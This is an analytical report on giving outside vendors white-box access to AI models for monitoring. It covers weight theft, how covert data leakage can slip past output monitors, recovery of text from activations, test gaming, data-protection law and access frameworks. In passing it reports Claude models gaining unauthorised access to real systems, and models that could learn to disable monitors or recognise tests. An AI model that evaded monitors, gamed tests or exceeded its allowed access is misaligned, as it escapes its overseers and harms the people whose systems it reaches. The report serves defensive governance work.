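The number $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often such mismatches occur on an honest server, and $\lambda_j$ controls how much weight each new answer gets. With honest traffic, each factor averages at most 1, so the product rarely grows. The full method averages seven such products, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, as long as the prompts and software resemble those used for calibration.

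The method caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties. On one of the four models, this leaked about 0.03 bits per token and went undetected for 250 answers. At that rate, smuggling out the 144-gigabyte model would take 38 trillion tokens, so checking outputs can make bulk theft of weights very slow. It can't protect small secrets, though, because a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

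An attacker could hide much more data in exported activations. Changing only the last bit of each number could hide 10,000 bits in a single vector, more than 300,000 times as much per token as in that undetected attack. A trusted server could recompute the activations and compare them, but the last bits are the most likely to differ even between uncompromised machines. The developer could round those bits off before export, which would leave less room for hidden data but somewhat reduce the vendor's precision.

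### The vendor as a way in

A thief may find the vendor easier to attack than the developer. RAND lists "vendors with access to information" among its 38 routes, along with outside services and code that a developer builds into its own systems. A monitoring vendor can fit all three descriptions, because it employs people who know the model, holds credentials for the developer's systems and supplies software that runs next to the weights.

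The software is the most direct route. A probe is only a list of numbers, but the program that collects activations and applies the probe has to run where the activations are. If someone tampered with an update to that program, the developer would itself install the attacker's code. Refitting probes for each new model will make updates frequent, often just before a launch, when the developer has little time to inspect them. Sending only new coefficients and leaving the program unchanged would avoid much of this risk.

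Limits on data can't stop staff from passing on what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of a developer's methods. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A vendor's engineers will need to know a model's size and layout to build a monitor for it, and they will still know these details when they start work for a competitor.

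An outside tester has already had a credential stolen. METR (2026), which tests models for several leading developers, described two security incidents of its own that year. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had written with little checking. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

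METR didn't notice sooner partly because its normal work uses so many tokens and produces so many error messages. A month earlier, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) had described strict controls, including a rule that staff could reach most services only from approved devices, but the stolen key was on a machine outside those controls.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold results only from public models, but it also contained some confidential data from other models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered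 the flaw or saw anything private.

Neither incident put weights at risk, because METR held none. The key in the first incident worked only for public models, and the researcher involved had no access to anything more sensitive. That separation limited the damage more than the rules about devices did. A vendor with white-box access would have to maintain the same separation while holding something far more attractive to thieves.

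An outside company's mistake can also cause harm without a break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### How much risk a vendor adds

Supporters of outside monitoring can object that developers already trust many people with similar or greater access. Developers' own engineers work with the weights every day. Cloud companies host the weights, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a model can be no safer than the companies whose computers it runs on. Many contractors also have access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, over eleven months, roughly 50,000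 people used Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Compared with all these people, half a dozen specialists from a monitoring company may seem a minor addition.

Whether they are minor depends on how strictly the developer already limits access. Assume, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else in. With 300 such people, the chance of at least one breach is 25.9% a year, and adding six raises it to 26.4%. If the developer has cut the number to 20, the chance is 2.0%, and adding six raises it to 2.6%, an increase of almost a third. The objection is strongest for developers whose security is poor, and it will weaken as they move towards RAND's higher levels.

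The comparison with contractors is also weaker than it looks. Those 50,000 people could send prompts and read replies, which creates a risk of misuse but hardly any risk of weight theft. Cloud companies are a closer match because they hold the weights. But a developer needs computers to train or run a large model and can manage without a monitoring vendor, and a large cloud company can afford far more security staff than a startup can. A vendor that served several developers would also create a new kind of risk, because one break-in could expose all of them.

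Most of the added risk comes from what the vendor takes off the developer's systems. RAND warns that a single less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise excellent protection, and a copy held by the vendor would be a case of this. A vendor whose staff work on the developer's machines, under the developer's rules, adds only a few more insiders. A vendor that sends in a probe's coefficients and gets back scores adds even less risk. Fear of weight theft is therefore a good reason for a developer to refuse to hand over the model or an unlimited stream of activations, but a poor reason to refuse to run an outsider's probe and report the scores.

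## Confidentiality: what activations reveal about customers and developers

A developer can keep its weights secure and still expose the people who use its model. Suppose a client asks a bank's chatbot, "Can I pause my mortgage while I have chemotherapy?" The activations for that sentence are of little use for copying the model, but an outsider could learn about the client's illness and debts from them. White-box monitoring may also reveal the developer's training methods to the vendor and the vendor's testing methods to the developer.

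### Recovering text from numbers

An activation vector may reveal the text it came from, even though it is a list of several thousand numbers with no names or words in it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a way to recover text from embeddings, which companies have often assumed to be anonymous. An embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage so that software can search by meaning. To recover the passage, a model guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the original embedding and corrects the guess. This method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes.

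*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial products. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health requests easier to recover. The two experiments used different texts and settings, so the lower rates here don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

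A language model's activations can reveal more than an embedding, because there is one vector for every token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of the usual design, if training starts from random weights, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last token is zero. The paper also reports no matches among about 5 billion pairs of real prompts.

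The vectors therefore identify the text, but an attacker still has to find it. The method that Nikolaou and colleagues propose relies on the fact that each vector depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. An attacker who has the weights tries possible first tokens until one produces the right vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the next. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most

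$$T \times V \quad \text{trials, instead of} \quad V^T$$

Recovering 20 tokens one at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ for trying every possible sequence. The attack needs far fewer in practice because it uses gradients to pick likely candidates. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

Small errors in the vectors don't prevent recovery. The method still works if the error $e$ in each vector satisfies

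$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest candidates. Rounding off the last bits of exported activations, which would leave a thief less room to hide stolen weights, may therefore do little for the bank's client.

Few monitoring vendors would have the weights of a closed model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers with and without the weights, including an outside safety auditor who does the agreed work but quietly keeps the activations. Even without the weights, the auditor can run other texts through the model, collect the resulting activations, and train a second model to translate activations back into text. A vendor needs the same pairs of texts and activations to fit a probe, so it could already have the material for this attack.

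Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant of the token-by-token method. The main results on activations are:

| Researchers | Model and text | What the attacker had | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 100 prompts of 20 tokens | Weights and every token's activation | Every token, in 28 seconds on average |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 prompts of 10 tokens | Weights and every token's activation | Every token, in about 9 minutes on average |
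| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, 200 prompts of 10 tokens | Weights and every token's activation | 97.5% of prompts exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | Weights and every token's activation | Nearly all of it (token-matching score of 87 out of 100) |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, prompts of about 26 tokens | Activations, plus examples for training | 61% of prompts exactly |

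These are small open-weight models, and the perfect scores are for short prompts, but size alone may not offer much protection. Dong and colleagues recovered text closer to the original from a 70-billion-parameter model than from the 8-billion-parameter one, although the attack with weights took seven times as long. The success of the attack without weights depended much more on the type of text. It worked well on long mental-health questions but could not produce meaningful versions of long coding prompts, which were unlike its training examples.

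The remaining errors do little to protect privacy. Słowikowski and Majewski found that most failures involved common function words, while words that carry the meaning were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker might miss "my" in the client's question and still recover "mortgage" and "chemotherapy". The attacker can also tell when a guess is wrong, because running the wrong guess through the model gives a vector that doesn't match.

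Activations also expose the model's answers. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) reports reconstructing both prompts and responses from activations in systems that divide a model between two computers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a server that follows every rule and works only from the activations it is supposed to receive, so the recipient doesn't have to break into anything.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding and added noise, and could stop the attack that doesn't need the model's weights only by badly damaging the model's output. In a divided model, noise affects the output because the second computer has to finish the answer from the noisy activations. With an outside monitor, a developer could add noise only to the monitor's copy, which would leave the answer unaffected but make the probe somewhat less accurate. Sending only the probe's scores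 is safer still, if the developer limits how many probes the vendor can run on the same token.

### Traits that the client never stated

Activations may reveal what the model inferred from a client's text as well as the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context gives clues to them. A careful reader of the conversation could often infer the same traits, but the autoencoder lets someone learn them from the activations alone and produces a written record.

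When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages, descriptions of its activations named the language well before the reply began, although the researchers considered the model's clues spurious. A company that stored these descriptions could hold a record of a customer's supposed origins that the customer never supplied and that might be false.

The descriptions also sometimes quote whole sentences from the conversation. They are too short to reproduce a long conversation, but one sentence can contain a diagnosis or an account number. A company that wants to keep such details out of the activations has to remove them before the model reads the text.

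### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses Goodfire's probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter them out before further processing. Goodfire described the system in October 2025. The probes read the activations of a "sidecar" model rather than those of the model that answers the customer. The sidecar is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and processes the same messages.

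A sparse autoencoder converts each of the sidecar's activation vectors into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier then uses these features to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none. Goodfire reports a score of 96% on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. The same Llama model scored 51% when asked directly to find personal data. Larger language models did about as well as the classifier but cost between 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much.

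To protect customer privacy, Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages, so it trained the probes entirely on examples written by a language model. Simple probes that did well on these examples did much worse on real messages. Rakuten chose the probes that used the sparse autoencoder because their performance dropped less. A vendor that can't see customer data needs the customer's help to test whether its probes work.

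Goodfire also solved the problem without reading activations, by training a smaller, conventional text classifier on the same examples. The classifier matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal details, and beat it when finding half of a detail was enough. Goodfire's argument for the probe is that Rakuten can add more probes to the same sidecar at almost no extra cost.

Because it used a sidecar, Rakuten also didn't have to ask for access to another developer's model. This works for personal data because any capable model can find it in the text. A bank that wanted to catch a hidden plan in a closed model would still need that model's activations.

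### Who is responsible under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data for a controller and must follow its instructions. A monitoring vendor could have either role, or neither:

| Arrangement | Vendor's likely role |
|---|---|
| The bank hires the vendor to monitor an open-weight model | The bank's processor |
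| The developer hires the vendor to monitor a closed model that the bank uses | A sub-processor, working for the bank's processor |
| The developer hires the vendor to monitor its own consumer chatbot | The developer's processor |
| The vendor supplies a probe and receives no data | Neither |
| The vendor keeps activations to improve products for other clients | Controller for that use |

A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in a sub-processor, so in the second arrangement the developer can't add the vendor without giving the bank a chance to object. But a developer that monitors for its own purposes, such as checking whether its model is dangerous, may itself be a controller for that work.

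An independent vendor is harder to classify as a processor. A vendor that looks only for what the developer tells it to look for fits the definition. If it chooses its own targets and reports to a regulator, it is probably making a controller's decisions and would need its own legal basis for using the client's data. Contracts for independent monitoring should settle this in advance, because a vendor that acts as a controller is one even if the contract calls it a processor.

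The law is also unsettled on whether stored activations are personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that they are the user's text in another form and deserve the same protection. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data-protection commissioner that a model's weights aren't personal data. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Both opinions concern what remains in the weights after training, not what a customer's activations contain.

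A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers a closer comparison. An EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending partly on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.

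Model weights work somewhat like a decoding key for activations. A developer has the weights, so it would struggle to argue that stored activations are anonymous. A vendor without the weights has a better argument, but the attack by Dong and colleagues weakens it if the vendor can also collect activations for its own texts. To count as personal data, the recovered text would still have to relate to an identifiable person. A question about chemotherapy, for example, might not identify anyone until someone links it to an account number.

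An alarm such as "account 4821, fraud probe, 0.97" contains none of the client's words, but it is almost certainly personal data because it is about an identifiable person. It may also be false, and where misconduct is rare, most alarms may be. People generally have the right to see and correct data about themselves, but a company that revealed every alarm would help attackers learn what its monitor detects. How much the company could withhold would depend on exceptions in the law and the facts of the case.

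A promise not to retain data needs to cover more than text. If the contract mentions only "prompts and outputs", the vendor could delete both and keep activations from which someone could reconstruct the text. The bank should therefore ask separately about activations, written descriptions, scores and alarms. Vendors are unlikely to store every activation, since one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation take up about 20 megabytes in a large model. They will more often want to keep the flagged sessions, which they need to investigate false alarms and improve the probe. Those sessions are also likely to be among the most sensitive.

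Data-protection law doesn't cover every secret a customer might reveal. For example, a company's plan to buy a competitor or the hidden instructions a business writes for its chatbot may contain no personal data. Activations can expose both when the model processes them, and the business would have to rely mainly on its contract and trade-secret law.

### One vendor, two rival developers

Developers also have reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal evaluations, and Apollo Research's assignment includes examining whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls. Such work can reveal which training methods succeed or fail and what the next model can do, and a competitor could use that knowledge even without access to weights or activations.

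The conflict is sharpest when one vendor serves two competitors. The ties can be close. For example, Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI, lists OpenAI's rival Anthropic among its investors on its website. An investor doesn't automatically learn about a company's work for clients, but OpenAI has good reason to ask what Anthropic can see. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose such financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort, but it only makes the developer aware that a conflict exists.

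A vendor can assign a separate team to each developer, with separate computers and files. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people, so serving four developers this way would take 24 specialists, and the field has few. Managers who supervise several teams could still carry information between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, in which only part of an audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to accept conclusions it can't check.

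A developer can also forbid the vendor from reusing what it learns. The ban is fairly easy to define for files such as activations, labelled examples and fitted probes, but much harder to define for know-how, which engineers carry from one client to the next.

A broad ban would also remove one of the main benefits of a shared vendor. If the vendor found that one developer's model had learned to disable its monitor, it could make a rival's customers safer by checking the rival's model for the same behaviour. A contract could allow the vendor to share the type of failure but not the training method that caused it, though sometimes a description of the failure will reveal the method.

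Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods both for auditors who join AI companies and for company employees who become auditors. OpenAI's rules for its outside assessors also include "cool off periods". After a year's wait, much of what a person knows about a fast-moving developer would be out of date, but that person would lose a year of career opportunities, and someone may have to pay for the wait. Specialists might avoid monitoring work if it barred them from the best-paid jobs. Waiting periods may also be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

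### Why vendors hide their tests

Vendors need to keep some secrets from developers too. Suppose a vendor writes 100 scenarios in which a trading agent can hide a loss. A developer that sees them could add them to its training data, each paired with an honest answer. The model might learn to be honest in general or only in those 100 scenarios, and it would pass the test either way. Similarly, a model trained against the vendor's probe would pass it whether the model had become honest or had only learned to evade the probe.

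When a vendor sends test prompts to a closed model, the prompts reach the developer's servers, and a later training run may include them by accident. The vendor should therefore assume that any scenario it has used is no longer secret, and keep others in reserve.

Reserved scenarios can also show whether a model has learned the test. If it behaves honestly in 95 of the 100 known scenarios but only 60 of 100 new ones of the same kind, the gap is 35 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is

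$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

or about 5 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The new scenarios might simply be harder, however. The vendor can rule this out by writing all 200 at once and choosing at random which ones to reveal.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their labelled examples secret, because a developer that obtained them could fit its own probe in an afternoon and stop paying for the vendor's. But a vendor that keeps its examples to itself needs the model's activations to fit the probe, and access to them reintroduces the risks to weights and customers' text.

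Keeping a test secret can also hide its flaws. A developer that can't see the test can't object that its labels are wrong, and customers can't tell whether it was demanding or careless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect them from gaming, but also to give companies a chance to correct factual errors. A vendor could meet both aims by showing the developer the disputed cases after the test and not using them again.

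The probe itself is harder to keep secret because it has to run where the activations are. A developer with good security will want to inspect any software that runs next to its weights, which would reveal the probe's coefficients. Unless special hardware can hide the coefficients, the vendor must either reveal its probe to the developer or ask the developer to run code it hasn't fully checked.

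## Structured access: using a model's internals without holding its weights

Structured access is permission to carry out chosen operations on a model without receiving its weights. A developer gives a vendor this kind of access when it runs the vendor's probe on its own servers and returns only the scores. Toby Shevlane presented the idea in 2022 as a way to deploy AI systems safely, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Every closed commercial chatbot offers a basic form of it. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access outside researchers need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report and others for the finding that existing interfaces were not deep or flexible enough for much outside research.

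The deepest form of structured access is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. It allows every white-box technique they list except copying the weights.

Researchers can already study large models on someone else's machines with NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) mention in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. But these tools serve open-weight models, whose weights need no protection. Casper and colleagues consider designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface for closed models an open problem.

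### How an interface could work

Suppose a vendor wants to fit a deception probe to a closed model. It has 2,000 transcripts of about 1,000 tokens each, in which a trading agent reports on its day. In half of them the agent admits a loss, and in the other half it hides one. An interface could handle the job like this:

1. The vendor writes code to fit and test the probe, and tries it on a mock model that the developer supplies for practice. It then submits the code and the transcripts.
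2. The developer's software compares the code with a list of permitted operations. The list might allow code to fit a classifier to one layer's activations, but not to return the gradient of an output score, which can contain a row of the weights. Staff review anything that the list doesn't cover.
3. The code runs beside the model, on a machine with no internet connection.
4. A filter blocks everything except the agreed results, such as the probe's accuracy at each layer and one score per transcript. A rate limit caps the number of jobs and the amount of data.
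5. The system logs who submitted the job, which version of the model it used and what data left. Both sides keep a copy.
6. The vendor receives the results. The probe stays on the server, where the developer can later run it on live traffic.

One layer's activations for these 2 million tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, at 20 kilobytes per token. The 2,000 scores take up 8 kilobytes.

Developers have reason to build some of these controls anyway. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks signatories to restrict access to unreleased weights to authorised people and software, review interface code for leaks, and use methods such as output limits.

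The filter is hard to get right, because a harmless-looking result can contain a raw activation. Many probes start from the average activation of a group of examples. Suppose the vendor requests the average over $n$ transcripts, then the average over the same transcripts plus one more. It can calculate

$$(n+1)\,\bar h_{n+1} - n\,\bar h_n = h_{n+1}$$

which is the exact activation vector of the extra transcript. If that transcript came from a customer, the vendor could try to recover the text. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, but random noise helps. If the interface adds a little noise to each average and $n$ is 1,000, the subtraction makes the noise about 1,400 times larger, while the averages themselves remain useful. The interface also has to limit repeated requests, or the vendor could average the noise away.

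### The same task in a secure room

The main alternative to a remote interface is a secure room at the developer's site, where outsiders work on the developer's machines with much freer access to the model. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible and efficient, and cite nuclear inspection as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear facilities.

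The deception probe would go differently in the two settings:

| Part of the task | Remote interface | Secure room |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a layer | Submit a job that tests every layer | Test every layer and look at the activations |
| Explaining a false alarm | Guess the cause and submit a job to check | Inspect the activations, steer the model and test again |
| Trying a new method | Wait for the developer to permit it | Start at once, if the software is on the machine |
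| Refitting the probe to a new model | Resubmit the old job | Go back to the site |
| Monitoring live traffic | Can continue indefinitely | Ends with the visit, unless the developer keeps the probe running |
| Hiding the transcripts from the developer | Difficult | Difficult |

An interface limits the vendor most when something goes wrong. Suppose the probe also raises an alarm whenever the agent writes fiction. In the room, a researcher could spend an afternoon comparing activations for stories and lies. Through the interface, the vendor has to submit each idea as a separate job. If each job needs a day's review, testing 30 ideas takes six weeks, which is longer than the 20 business days that the EU code considers enough for most evaluations. Automatic approval would remove most of the delay, but only for operations the developer had anticipated and put on the list.

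The room is a poor place to run a monitor because the monitor has to keep working after the researchers leave. A vendor would do best to develop its probe on site, then run and refit it through an interface.

Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work, but in 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible", mainly because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These problems hinder compulsory international inspections more than the voluntary visits they recommend in the meantime. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in 2026, which shows that such visits are possible.

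Neither setting does much for the vendor's own secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the difficulty with sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

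$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

For the deception probe, the first overlap contains the activations. The second contains the vendor's code and transcripts, which the developer may want to inspect before it lets the vendor use them with the model. An interface shrinks the first overlap because the vendor can work with scores instead of activations, but the second doesn't shrink if the developer checks every job. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, faced this problem when they tested OpenAI's o3. They used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

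Openness also has some advantages for the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment on an early audit by the group now called METR. Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work.

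### Securing a remote connection

Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on intent. An evaluator who accidentally posts a password online scores lowest on both, while a spy who infers a model's secrets from a chip's power use scores highest. METR's stolen API key would score near the bottom of both scales, which suggests that a vendor should fix its everyday security before defending against attacks that measure power use.

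They sort the technical defences into five groups, which apply to the deception probe as follows:

| Group | What it protects in this case | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The weights and the vendor's transcripts during the calculation | Computing on encrypted data; secure enclaves |
| Output privacy | Activations that someone could work out from the results | Added noise; isolated test environments |
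| Input verification | The identity of the model and the probe | Digital signatures; fingerprints of files |
| Output verification | The accuracy of the reported scores | Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing else; tamper-evident logs |
| Flow governance | The rules on who may do what | Separate roles; isolated networks; bandwidth limits |

These tools are not equally ready. Passwords, separate roles and bandwidth limits are routine in other industries. Computing on encrypted data could in principle let a vendor test a model without being able to read it, but Tlaie and Farrell said the technique was far from ready for modern language models. They were also unsure whether the mathematical proofs would work at that scale. They considered secure enclaves the most promising way to protect inputs, but in early 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

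### A taxonomy of access

A developer and a vendor negotiating access need a shared vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues propose one for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It covers access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Information comes in four types, each with three degrees of disclosure:

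| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources that the developer excluded; risky topics it included | Share of the data on risky topics; how much got past filters | Full breakdown; how the developer collected and filtered the data; controlled searches |
| Deployment | The model's standing instructions; its tools and permissions | Private tool settings; settings for choosing tokens | Design of the software around an agent |
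| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and error rates | Direct access to safety classifiers and their data |

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluations lasting one to three weeks tend to find only obvious problems, while longer ones give evaluators time to design new tests and repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluators tested.

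More of one aspect can sometimes make up for less of another. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 10% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 900 samples to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, while one who can see output probabilities can read it from a single request. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the aspects aren't fully interchangeable. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) may be very hard to find without white-box access, even for someone who has all the training data.

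They combine the three aspects into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and replies; raw chain of thought; versions from during training; versions without safeguards | AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, output probabilities and safety classifiers' responses | AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with any objective, and the safety classifiers themselves |
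| Information | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | More on deployment and internal evaluations | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |
| Standard in the EU code, in the authors' view | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

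A monitoring vendor fits awkwardly into this scheme. It needs activations, which the scheme includes only in AL3, but it doesn't need most of the other access at that level, such as full training data. It also needs access for as long as the model is in use. Charnock and colleagues say developers can mix levels, so a contract could combine AL3 access to activations with AL1 information, but it would still have to define its own time frame.

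The proposed safeguards come largely from other industries. Developers can limit each evaluator's access to what the job requires, keep audit trails, and issue accounts that expire automatically. Contracts can cover confidentiality and what the evaluator may test. On site, developers can screen and escort visitors and provide rooms for reading documents. A single point of contact would reduce the burden on the developer's staff.

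The paper concludes that these measures can probably control the risks, and that leading developers could offer AL2 now. It has less evidence for AL3. In January 2026, it reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, goes further.

### Apollo's case for equal access

In May 2026, Apollo Research made three recommendations to developers and governments, mainly to deal with models that recognise tests.

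Apollo first proposes that outside evaluators get access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. This minimum includes something that Charnock and colleagues had reserved for their highest level four months earlier.

This disagreement could have legal consequences, because companies that sign the EU code commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Charnock and colleagues based their levels on the access that outsiders had publicly received. Apollo points to what developers do themselves, such as Anthropic's study of activations in Mythos Preview. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which favours Apollo's reading for evaluations of deception. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge may not need activations.

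Anthropic used steering to make Mythos Preview less aware of tests. Apollo's second recommendation is that developers that steer their models this way offer outsiders an equivalent "steerable endpoint". An evaluator could send a prompt, choose how strongly to steer the model and read the reply, without seeing the activations or the steering direction. This would add little risk to the weights, but the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had found the right direction. The developer could reduce that problem by letting evaluators submit their own directions, while still returning only text.

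The third recommendation is parity of access. If a developer's internal evaluations relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Developers have a serious security objection to parity. A rule that gave every outsider the same access as an employee would undo a developer's efforts to limit how many people can reach the model's internals. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could seriously weaken model security.

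Much of this objection doesn't apply to Apollo's wording, because "functionally equivalent" access need not be identical. An employee might fit a probe by downloading activations, but an outsider can fit the same probe through an interface that returns only scores, which leaves less to steal. This works well for a known test and less well for open-ended research, where the secure room is closer to what an employee has.

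The exception is a bigger weakness, since Apollo doesn't say who decides whether a developer has shown that outsiders don't need some form of access. A developer that made this decision itself could refuse almost any form of access. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring developers that sign it to describe to the EU's AI Office the access that internal and external evaluators received. The office could compare the two descriptions and ask about any difference.

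Parity also gives outsiders no access to a model's internals if the developer never examines them itself. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in doesn't mention activations, so parity alone might not have entitled an outside investigator to them. Parity could also discourage a secretive developer from using white-box methods internally. Apollo's minimum would prevent this, so it is the more important of the two recommendations for a monitoring vendor.

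### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring access to internals. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

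Appendix 3.4 of the code entitles evaluation teams to adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. Appendix 3.5 extends this standard to independent external evaluators and forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

These promises don't give a commercial vendor a right to see internals. The developer chooses the evaluators and makes the first decision about what is "appropriate". It can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, or if it searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The code also requires external evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, which could exclude a startup that gets much of its income from that developer.

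Both appendices concern evaluations, but a monitor has to run after release. For released models, Measure 3.5 of the code calls for giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The measure doesn't list activations. It protects evaluators who follow its rules from retaliation, and normally stops a developer from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

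The European Commission can also request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to its *Article 92* page. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The law firm CMS reports that a draft of the detailed rules also allowed the Commission to require access to the weights and the machines that host them. If the Commission appointed a vendor as an expert, the vendor could therefore examine a closed model against the developer's wishes, but it would be doing one evaluation for the Commission rather than selling a monitor.

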